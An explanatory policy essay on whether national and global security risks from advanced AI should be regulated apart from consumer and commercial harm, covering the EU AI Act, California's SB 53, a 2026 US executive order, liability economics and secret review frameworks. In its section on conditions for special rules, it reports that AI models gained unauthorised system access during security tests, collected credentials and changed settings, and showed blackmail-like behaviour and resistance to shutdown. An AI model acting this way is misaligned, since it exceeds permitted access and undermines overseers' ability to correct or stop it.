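# Should National and Global Security Risks from Advanced AI Be Regulated as Separate Categories?

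## How AI rules sort risks into categories

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by sorting systems into classes according to the danger they pose. A system's class determines what a company must do before selling it and what happens if it hurts someone. Scholars call this risk-based regulation, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach worldwide. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable models, both work this way. Executive Order 14409, which the US president issued in June 2026, follows the approach more loosely.

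AI risks range from a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants to a model that could help someone cut off a city's power. Lawmakers disagree about whether national and global security risks should be regulated as a separate category from harm to consumers and businesses. The consequences of separating them depend on what a legal category does.

### From the label to the remedy

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) uses a list of five tasks that every risk-based regulator faces, taken from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator decides who or what is at risk, decides how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risk, assigns it to a category, and links the category to institutions and resources. The last task matters most in practice. Classification creates duties that someone must enforce, enforcement requires evidence, and people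 who are harmed may or may not have a remedy.

Canada's federal government uses a simple questionnaire to sort projects by risk. According to *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026), anyone running a federal project that automates a decision about people must first answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers produce a score from Level I to Level IV. Level I requires basic documentation. Level IV, which covers decisions such as parole, requires outside peer review, source-code transparency, a human who can override the system in real time, and a new certification every year.

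California's SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The incident reports are exempt from the public-records law. Violations of SB 53 carry civil penalties.

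The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a different label, "covered frontier model", though the same model could carry both labels at once. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, assigns it based on a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The label imposes no mandatory duties on developers. They may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out being read as a licensing requirement, and it creates no right enforceable in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that participating developers have limited ability to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order contains no defined standard.

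Lawyers use *ex ante* for measures that apply before harm happens, such as testing and licensing, and *ex post* for those that apply afterwards, such as lawsuits and fines. Most regimes mix the two in varying proportions. California, for example, requires reports before release and imposes penalties after a breach. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts Europe's precautionary bans with American reliance on voluntary guidelines.

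### Four kinds of harm

The debate turns on four terms:

- A national security risk is a threat to a particular state's defence, critical infrastructure or ability to govern, as that state judges it.
- A global security risk is a threat of severe harm across many countries, whichever state or company causes it.
- Consumer harm is injury, loss or unfair treatment of identifiable people who use an AI product or face a decision made with one.
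- Commercial harm is loss to businesses, such as breach of contract, copying of protected work or unfair competition.

The words "as that state judges it" matter because the boundary of national security is hard to draw. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice tried to give the term a common European meaning, tying it to the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. But Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law describes public security, the ordinary business of police and emergency services, by reference to much the same interests. The court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is, a test that is difficult to apply to a piece of software before anyone has bought it.

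In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk": death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An explosion in one city could pass that threshold without affecting any other country, so a catastrophic risk under SB 53 is not necessarily a global security risk.

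The four kinds of risk also overlap. The purposes of Executive Order 14409 include hardening government networks and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, a commercial loss that the government treats as a security matter. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale danger from the most capable models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, a passage from the Act's preamble, includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and discriminatory content under that term. Such overlap seems unavoidable because the four terms describe consequences, and one event can have several. If a hostile state causes a blackout, that is a national security matter and also a consumer harm to the patient whose ventilator stops.

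### Four ways to sort

A rule that applies before harm occurs needs a criterion that a company or an official can check in advance. This is usually a threshold, a number above which heavier duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, says that thresholds are always imperfect because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold applies at a single point. It proposes judging a threshold by how early anyone can know whether it has been met, how easily they can measure this, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

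Sorting by use is the oldest approach and the core of the EU AI Act's risk tiers. The Act's list of "high-risk" purposes includes employment decisions and credit scoring, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The advantage of this approach is that it places duties on the uses that hurt people and exempts others, such as spam filtering. But a general-purpose model has no single use, so the European Commission's draft guidelines look at what the provider has written. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its instructions, technical documentation and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The provider's own documents therefore largely determine the system's class, which is a reason for concern. *The California Report* cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that rules may fail when companies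 alone decide whether the rules cover them.

Sorting by capability means testing what a model can do. If a rule aims to stop people from misusing a model to break into computers, testing how well the model does this is about as direct a measure as a rule can use, and other testers can try to reproduce the result. However, nobody can test a finished model before it has been trained. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that capability tests give only a lower bound, because a model that fails may still have an ability that the testers did not manage to draw out. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models on record, so the threshold changes as the field advances. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model over that threshold belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it also poses a systemic risk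 as the Act defines one.

Because capability is hard to measure early, lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts above 10^26, ten times higher. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares compute to enriched uranium because both can be counted and detected and come from few suppliers. The paper also explains that training compute can mislead because it leaves out the computing a model does while answering, which increasingly determines how well it performs. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that more efficient algorithms and distillation (training a small model on a large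 one's output) also make compute thresholds go out of date. *The California Report* would use compute only as a simple first filter. California's threshold is already under review, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comment on the definitions until June 2026.

The remaining approach starts from the size of the possible outcome, as SB 53 does with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. This comes closest to what most people mean by a dangerous technology, and it does not depend on how engineers currently build models. But someone has to forecast the outcome. Severity alone is also not enough, because the AI Act, like most risk management, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance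 is not. It is hard to tell 1% from 5% for an event that has never happened, and they accept that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be impossible to quantify.

In practice, laws combine these criteria. SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers, defines the risks they must manage by outcome, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

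### What "separate" can mean

People who call for a separate security category may mean any of three arrangements, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest form of separation is a higher tier within one law. The AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those with systemic risk, and largely the same regulator oversees both. A company that disputes its tier does so under a single body of rules, and evidence about one kind of harm can inform decisions about another.

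A separate law with its own agency goes further. The agency regulates security risks with its own staff, powers and definitions, while consumer authorities continue to operate alongside it. SB 53 partly follows this model. It is a distinct statute, and its incident reports go to an emergency-services office, but that office is not a dedicated AI regulator.

Treating security separately can mean placing it in a higher tier, which adds scrutiny, or exempting it, which reduces scrutiny. An exemption takes the matter out of the ordinary law and may put nothing in its place. The *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) excludes AI systems under Article 2(3) to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 has a smaller exemption, which leaves risk from lawful federal government activity out of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

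### One model, three harms

Suppose a company sells a single general-purpose model. It gives a patient harmful medical advice, it screens job applicants for an employer, and it finds an exploitable flaw in the software that runs a power grid. The existing rules sort the three like this:

| Way of sorting | Medical advice | Job screening | Power-grid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (EU AI Act) | High-risk if the system is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
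| Capability (Order 14409) | Irrelevant to the label | Irrelevant to the label | May bring the whole model under the label |
| Training compute (EU, California) | Depends only on the model's training | Same class as the medical advice | Same class as the medical advice |
| Outcome (SB 53) | Outside | Outside | Inside only in some circumstances |

The job screening is the clearest case under the EU's use-based rules. A system on the Act's list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if a human reviews its output. The duties for such systems begin only on 2 December 2027, after the postponement that Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports. A different test applies to medical advice. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI product is high-risk if it falls under a listed product law, such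 as the one on medical devices, and that law requires third-party assessment. A chatbot sold as a general assistant could give the same bad advice without being a medical device.

The grid flaw gets the lightest treatment, even though it could do the most damage. The EU's list covers AI used in electricity supply only when it serves as a safety component. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, a system that monitors grid networks for cyberattacks falls outside the class because it works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A model that searches for flaws in grid software would seem to fall outside it for a similar reason.

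Capability and compute are properties of the model, so neither can be used to distinguish the three harms. If the model is labeled "covered" because of its hacking skill, it keeps that label when it is used to read job applications. If its training took 5 × 10^25 operations, it is above the European compute threshold and below the Californian one, however it is used. A smaller model that found the same flaw might be below both.

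SB 53 produces the least expected result because it covers only help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Unfair hiring is not on that list. Neither is bad medical advice, and 60 injuries from 60 conversations would hardly count as a single incident. An attack on the grid is inside the definition if the model carries it out unsupervised and the toll is high enough. If a person asks the model for a flaw in the grid and then carries out the attack, the case appears to be outside, however many people die.

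Who uses the model can also matter. If a European intelligence service ran the same search for flaws exclusively for national security purposes, the AI Act would not apply to that use. The employer's screening of applicants with the same model would still be high-risk.

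## Whether large-scale harm needs its own rules

Of the three harms in that example, the attack on the power grid is the most likely to cost more than the developer owns. The oldest argument for treating large-scale harm separately is based on this kind of shortfall. Two further arguments concern irreversible damage and victims who never dealt with the company. All three arguments are about the harm itself, so they can be judged without considering secrecy or executive power.

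### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

The usual way to make companies careful is to make them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell names four factors that determine whether lawsuits after harm work better than safety rules before it: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits have the advantage where companies understand the risk better than regulators do. The case for regulation is stronger where the company couldn't pay in full or nobody would sue.

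*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models the behaviour of parties that are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 gives them no more reason to be careful. Suppose a firm spends x on care, which gives a probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm whose assets A are smaller than L instead minimises roughly x + p(x)A, so it spends too little on safety. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage.

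Suppose an AI developer has assets of $20 billion and a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $200 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $100 million | $10 million |
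| Yearly saving | $100 million | $10 million |
| Saving minus the $50 million cost | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $40 million |

The firm declines the precaution even if it isn't reckless, because on these numbers it would need assets of $100 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

Whether real developers look like this is less clear. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which of them could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could and that many start-ups plausibly could not. Parts of this analysis are already out of date. Trout put the yearly revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company reportedly took in $16.8 billion,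 and Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that only two non-bank companies held more cash at the end of June. But Anthropic has also promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers of computing power, so they would have a claim on that money as well as any accident victims.

A company with several hundred billion dollars would pay for the precaution in the example without being required to. It would still spend too little on preventing damage in the trillions, and a smaller rival with an equally capable model would underspend at much lower levels of damage. Trout came to think, with some surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. In Trout's view, the race for market share, safety research that mostly benefits competitors, and overconfident founders matter more. Those pressures would make a firm less careful even if it could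 pay every claim.

### Insurance, punitive damages and strict liability

Insurance could encourage care, since an insurer that prices by risk would charge a careful firm less, but the firm in the example has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for the full $200 billion would be $200 million a year, and nine-tenths of it would pay for losses the firm would never have borne. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average outcome buys no insurance in this position. Governments could make insurance compulsory, which produces the right level of care if insurers can observe what the firm does. If they can't, the premium doesn't depend on how careful the firm is, and a fully insured firm takes no care.

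There is also not enough insurance to buy. Suppose the firm bought $20 billion of cover from an insurer that priced the precaution perfectly. The precaution would then save $10 million in premiums on top of the original $10 million, still far short of $50 million. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses, and that OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, expects insurers to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies come up for renewal. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that the entire insurance industry might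 lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government require AI developers to buy insurance for catastrophes only, from a specialised insurer that they might own jointly. The proposal is based on nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance and bear strict but capped liability. Trout accepts that this scheme does not replace regulation.

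Punitive damages, which are awards larger than the harm done, achieve nothing after a catastrophe because the firm is already bankrupt. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed applying them instead to smaller accidents whose causes resemble those of an uninsurable catastrophe. Suppose the same precaution also cut the yearly chance of a minor accident from 2% to 1%. If the minor accident carried an extra $4 billion in damages, the precaution would save the firm an expected $40 million a year, just enough to make it worth taking. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would have no precedent, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would send companies a noisy signal. Juries would have to estimate how closely the accident resembled a catastrophe that never happened.

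Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court expects. *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, calls for strict liability for the most advanced systems on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate risks that nobody can anticipate. A firm that must pay for every accident does have to consider whether to build the model at all. But strict liability adds nothing to the firm's assets, and it encourages precautions less than negligence does. If courts treat the $50 million precaution as the required standard under negligence, a firm that adopts it owes nothing after an accident. Adopting it then saves the firm the whole $20 million of expected liability, compared with $10 million under strict liability. The firm therefore needs assets of $50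 billion instead of $100 billion before it will adopt the precaution, so with $20 billion it still declines.

The Future of Life Institute would also let victims collect full damages from any company in the supply chain, including companies richer than the developer. This reduces risk only to the extent that those companies can control what the developer does.

Safety rules that apply in advance avoid the problem of firms being unable to pay for the harm they cause, because a firm must take the precaution as a condition of doing business. But these rules depend on a regulator who knows which precautions work. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. This argument does not depend on whether the harm threatens national or global security. Shavell's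 examples of harm that could exceed a company's assets include nightclub fires, spoiled food and drugs with side effects. A start-up with $5 million and a popular medical chatbot is more likely than Google to cause harm it can't pay for. Inability to pay is a good reason for *ex ante* rules, but it applies wherever the possible damage exceeds the developer's means, which includes some consumer products.

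### Harm that nobody can reverse

Compensation requires a surviving victim, a solvent payer and a working court, and the worst outcomes could leave none of these. A government could act as insurer of last resort, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that a government couldn't be made to pay for human extinction either. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) are otherwise sceptical of special rules for AI models, but in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* they accept that remedies after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage, which they compare to radioactive contamination.

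Consumer harms can be irreversible too. In April 2025 a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health, and his parents sued OpenAI. His death is a consumer harm, and no award can undo it. Governments have long required safety tests for medicines and cars because injuries can be permanent, and they did so without a security category.

A better version of the argument is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Product safety improves through accidents. Investigators study a car's first crashes, the manufacturer recalls it, and fewer people die. This works badly if the first accident does all the damage, or if a recall is impossible. A company can patch a faulty chatbot on its own servers the same evening, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), people in every country can copy them and nobody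 can get them back.

That difference is real, but it does not match the boundary between security and consumer harm. Engineers can usually restore a power grid after an attack, while intimate deepfakes may circulate for years. Delay also causes irreversible harm, such as when patients die waiting for a medicine that a withheld model would have helped to find. Irreversibility seems a better reason to require checks at particular steps, especially the publication of model weights, than to write separate laws for a whole class of models.

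### Victims who are strangers to the product

Customers have some protection before going to court, because they can read reviews, negotiate a warranty or switch to a competitor. But a family whose electricity fails after an AI-assisted attack has no contract with the developer and never chose its product.

Economists use the term "strangers" for people who are neither customers nor employees of the firm that harms them. Shavell's later paper *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* explains why the law should generally charge firms for the full harm they do to strangers: firms then take proper care, and prices reflect the product's true social cost. A judgment-proof firm cannot pay the full amount, so the problems of harm to strangers and inability to pay compound each other. Trout likewise finds that market pressure supplements liability much less when a product injures outsiders than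 when it injures its buyers. Trout expects firms' incentives to be most distorted for catastrophes that strike outsiders.

Disclosure rules have the same gap. Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words on risk because securities law protects investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for telling everyone else little about the risks they face, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. California's transparency reports already partly serve this purpose.

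Consumer uses of AI can also harm people who did not choose them. A job applicant does not choose the employer's screening software, and the victim of a deepfake may never have used an image generator. Factories have harmed their neighbours for two centuries, and lawmakers responded with nuisance suits and pollution permits. Harm to strangers shows that contracts and consumer choice are not enough, but this is as true for a rejected job applicant as for the victims of large-scale harm.

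### The case for using existing law

If all three arguments cut across the boundary, perhaps no new category is necessary. Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for technology-neutral rules, which govern an activity and its consequences whatever tool someone uses. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and each use raises different problems. A rule for the model itself has to ignore the details that make each use dangerous, so it is, in their phrase, broad in scope but shallow in substance.

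Technology-specific rules also encourage evasion. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, one way of editing genes. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, which gave them crops with similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks. An AI developer could similarly avoid a compute threshold by switching to methods that stay below it.

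Existing fields also have their own experts. Copyright lawyers and biosecurity officials use different tests and tolerate different amounts of risk, and one AI authority might do both jobs worse than they do. For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues recommend looking at every step from an idea to a genome, a live pathogen, a culture and its release. A model can help with the early steps, but the later ones still require materials, equipment and a laboratory. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials and license laboratories without deciding what counts as a frontier model.

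The Future of Life Institute replies that this leaves nobody in charge of the model. If schools, hospitals, banks and armies all use one system, several regulators each see only part of it, and none can easily tell which rules apply. The institute therefore wants a central federal authority for the most advanced systems, while other agencies keep their own fields. This criticism of sector law is fair, but it supports a general AI regulator at least as well as a security one.

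Another way to avoid separate categories is to rank all harms on one scale of severity and let duties rise with the rank. This has the appeal of treating a death from bad medical advice and a death from sabotage alike, and it would help regulators compare competing demands on their time. But severity determines how much protection people need and is a poor guide to which kind will work. Regulators can respond to a billing error that takes small sums from millions of customers by requiring refunds, but they need inspections beforehand to prevent an explosion that does the same total damage. Even with a common scale, they would still need separate procedures for different kinds of harm.

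### Three conditions for technology-specific rules

Wang and colleagues do leave room for exceptions. They would let regulators use technical properties such as compute as a last resort, if three conditions hold:

1. Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its potential harms.

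Cyberattack is strongest on plausibility. Anthropic's filing states that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware. It also discloses that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed settings. The first condition is harder to meet because computer-crime law already covers intrusions with any tool, and grid operators can patch their software whoever finds the flaw. However, prosecutors often cannot reach an attacker abroad. Whether a rule meets the third condition depends heavily on its design, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws first. Brief early access for defenders might meet this condition, but a ban on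 capable models would not.

For biological weapons, the severity is obvious, but the other points depend on the scenario. If a model mainly helps novices understand published methods, controls on materials and laboratories still stand in the way, and technology-neutral law remains practical. If it can design a weapon from ingredients that no one controls, those barriers fail and the first condition holds. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote that as of September 2025 no credible claim had emerged of a model suggesting a previously unknown route to such a weapon, though the field moves fast and this may have changed. A filter on a few dangerous topics hinders biologists far less than restricting a whole model does, so a narrow rule can satisfy the third condition on weaker evidence than a broad rule would need.

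Loss of control over an AI system is the clearest case under the first condition, because there may be no human attacker to prosecute or laboratory supply to cut off, and the harm comes directly from how the system works. Its plausibility is more contested. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. However, the company found no evidence that the four models in the security tests pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Those incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence of rebellion. They justify requiring monitoring and secure testing, which are a small burden compared with halting development. Chin also discusses a gradual loss of control. If that came about through thousands of separate systems, it would be hard to attribute to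 any one configuration, and a rule about individual models might miss it.

Harms outside security can also meet the conditions for special rules. Wang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with intimate deepfakes of real people and the third with facial recognition, both of which harm identifiable individuals. A mandatory filter on image generators could meet the same standard as one on pathogen design, and a single statute could require both.

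### Risks without a track record

The second condition requires evidence of plausibility, which is hard to supply because catastrophes of this kind have little or no history. Sceptics can fairly say that the 1-in-1,000 probability in the worked example is invented, and the result depends on that number. The $50 million precaution benefits society only if the yearly probability is above 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 10,000, it prevents $10 million in expected harm, for a net loss of $40 million.

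A decade without a catastrophe would give us almost no evidence about whether the yearly probability of one is 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The chance of such a decade would be 90%, 99% or 99.9% respectively.

Supporters of precaution answer that ignorance is itself a reason to act, at least when the possible loss is enormous. The Future of Life Institute would require developers to show that an advanced system is safe and beneficial before releasing it. But if nobody can estimate the probability of disaster, nobody can prove that it is low, so whichever side carries the burden of proof loses. A strict version of the rule would therefore amount to a ban, while developers could satisfy a lax version with paperwork alone. The case for precaution also applies to any feared disaster, including those that a withheld technology might have prevented.

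A more modest reply is that catastrophes often have countable precursors. Trout's proposed liability scheme covers events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses as well as those that did. A duty to report such near misses would build a record without waiting for a disaster. Cyber insurance developed somewhat like this. EconoFact describes insurers who began with almost no history of losses and improved their coverage and advice as incidents accumulated. AI changes faster than most insured risks, so old incidents will be a poorer guide, and some catastrophes might arrive without warning. Still, a reporting duty is a light enough burden to justify even when the probability of catastrophe is too low to justify requiring a licence to release, and it produces the evidence needed to decide on stricter rules.

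### Small harms in large numbers

Consumer harms, by contrast, happen constantly, and each one may be minor. In the worked example, the catastrophe has an expected cost of $200 million a year. An AI service that costs each of 100 million users $2 a year through bad advice or overcharging does the same expected damage. At $2,000 each, the loss equals that of the catastrophe itself, and it is certain. Consumer harms can therefore match a catastrophe in financial terms, and a law based only on single large events will undercount them.

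Liability can also fail when harm is scattered, because nobody hires a lawyer over $2. Shavell's third factor, the chance that no one will sue, is therefore a reason to regulate scattered harms in advance, just as inability to pay is a reason to regulate concentrated ones. Combining claims helps. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors, few of whom could have afforded to sue alone. But someone must first notice the pattern, and a person whom a hiring model rejects unfairly may never learn why.

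Concentrated and scattered harm differ even when their totals are equal. Ten thousand deaths in one city in a week would overwhelm its hospitals, while the same number across a continent over a year would not. Scattered harm leaves most of society working and allows time to change course. It also gives regulators data that they lack for rare disasters. A single scale of severity is also difficult to build because there is no agreed way to weigh some harms against each other, such as unfair rejections against deaths.

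Scattered harms can also interact. Chin points to second-order effects, such as political instability after AI causes mass unemployment, and to earlier work that distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, in which many tolerable losses gradually weaken the institutions that would normally contain them. An accumulative catastrophe could threaten many countries without any incident large enough to trigger a rule about catastrophes, and the first evidence would probably appear in the files of consumer agencies and employment tribunals.

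## Secrecy, executive power and competing priorities

Evidence about attackers rarely appears in such files. Intelligence agencies hold most of it, which is one reason to give security risks their own institutions. The danger from the model that finds a flaw in power-grid software, for example, depends partly on whether a hostile group is already inside the grid's networks. An intelligence agency may know this from intercepted messages, but it can't tell a consumer regulator without risking its source. The regulator could hire staff with security clearances, though, so this argument supports giving the existing regulator access to secrets more than creating a separate one.

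Publishing test results can also do harm. Regulators publish crash tests because they help drivers buy safer cars, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a grid controller would teach attackers the method, at least until operators patched the software. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) opposes the secrecy of the current American system but accepts that evaluators should withhold details that could help attackers.

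Unlike faulty brakes, attackers also adapt to what regulators disclose. If officials publish every task in a hacking test, attackers learn which techniques the test doesn't cover, and a developer could train its model to fail only the published tasks.

Speed also matters, because officials usually need months to publish a proposed rule and answer comments, while an attack using a new model could spread in days. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) compares such attacks to terrorism and pandemics, for which the US government already prepares, and uses scenarios to examine whether officials could detect and respond to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* severely criticizes the present system but still suggests that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Consumer regulators can also act quickly by ordering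 recalls, but recalls fail once a model's weights are public.

A security category can have public standards. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a class of "security-critical" sectors that would include frontier AI, civilian nuclear power and aviation. A developer would prepare a "national security case" before deploying a model and report incidents to a government agency afterwards. The agency would then help revise the developer's safety procedures. The developer's duties could be public even if the incident reports needed protection.

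### How an issue becomes a security issue

Many critics worry less about any particular rule than about what the word "security" allows governments to do. Their theory is called securitisation, and the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. They treat security as a status that people give to an issue, whatever the objective danger. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

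1. A political actor presents something as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", such as the nation or its values.
2. The actor claims that the threat is too urgent for normal political procedures.
3. An audience, such as the legislature or the public, accepts the claim.
4. The actor takes emergency measures, and the audience tolerates them.

If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the attempt remains a "securitising move".

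AI fits the first two steps easily. In 2023, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The fourth step has happened at least once, when the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market. The third step is more doubtful. Congress has passed no law giving the president such a power over AI models, and the president was himself a reluctant audience. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how he called off the first signing of what became Order 14409 about three hours before the ceremony. He said it might hinder America's lead over China. AI looks like a partial case, in which the emergency measures came before broad consent.

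The theory is seriously limited because it provides no way to distinguish real threats from invented ones, and a government can securitise a danger that warrants it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) adds that securitisation explains why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what governments do next. The United States, the EU and China use similar language about AI threats, yet their institutions turn it into different rules.

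### A standard that outsiders cannot read

The threshold in Order 14409's hacking test is classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the voluntary framework that explains how companies take part, but the White House declined to publish it.

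Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August 2026 and sued in September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government said on 30 October it was withholding all 30 records it had found. The records came to 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. For the framework, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations.

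The White House explained the rules to the firms it invited, while those it left out "remain in the dark", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out. A company that knows the rules can test its model early and plan its launch around a 30-day review, but a start-up that doesn't may promise customers a date before learning that its model is covered.

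This undermines one of the better arguments for secrecy, which is that hiding the threshold stops developers from tuning a model to score just below it. Large developers are best able to do this, and they are also the most likely to be told the threshold. Small competitors, independent researchers and customers certainly don't know it.

Evaluation is meant to let customers trust a product, but Londoño points out that if an approved model fails, an outsider cannot know whether the evaluators were competent or what they checked. It is also unclear whether government approval would protect the developer from a lawsuit. Mistakes inside the system may also be hard to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both assigns the label and sets the standard for it.

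Londoño wants the government to publish its definitions and criteria and restrict only the details that attackers could use. That seems right for most of the framework. It is less clear whether the exact threshold should be public, since publishing it would give every developer a reason to stay just below it.

### Courts, favourites and later presidents

Secret standards would be less worrying if companies could challenge them. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would immediately block any attempt to license models without a plausible basis in statute. One case gives this some support, since judges appear willing to review at least some security decisions. In March 2026, a federal judge partly blocked the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and AI CERTs reports that the Pentagon must now justify the label under ordinary administrative law.

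Courts have less to review when a system is voluntary. A company that postpones a launch because an official asked it to has no order to appeal. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic made every later request an implicit threat. Even if a company does sue, its model may be out of date before it wins.

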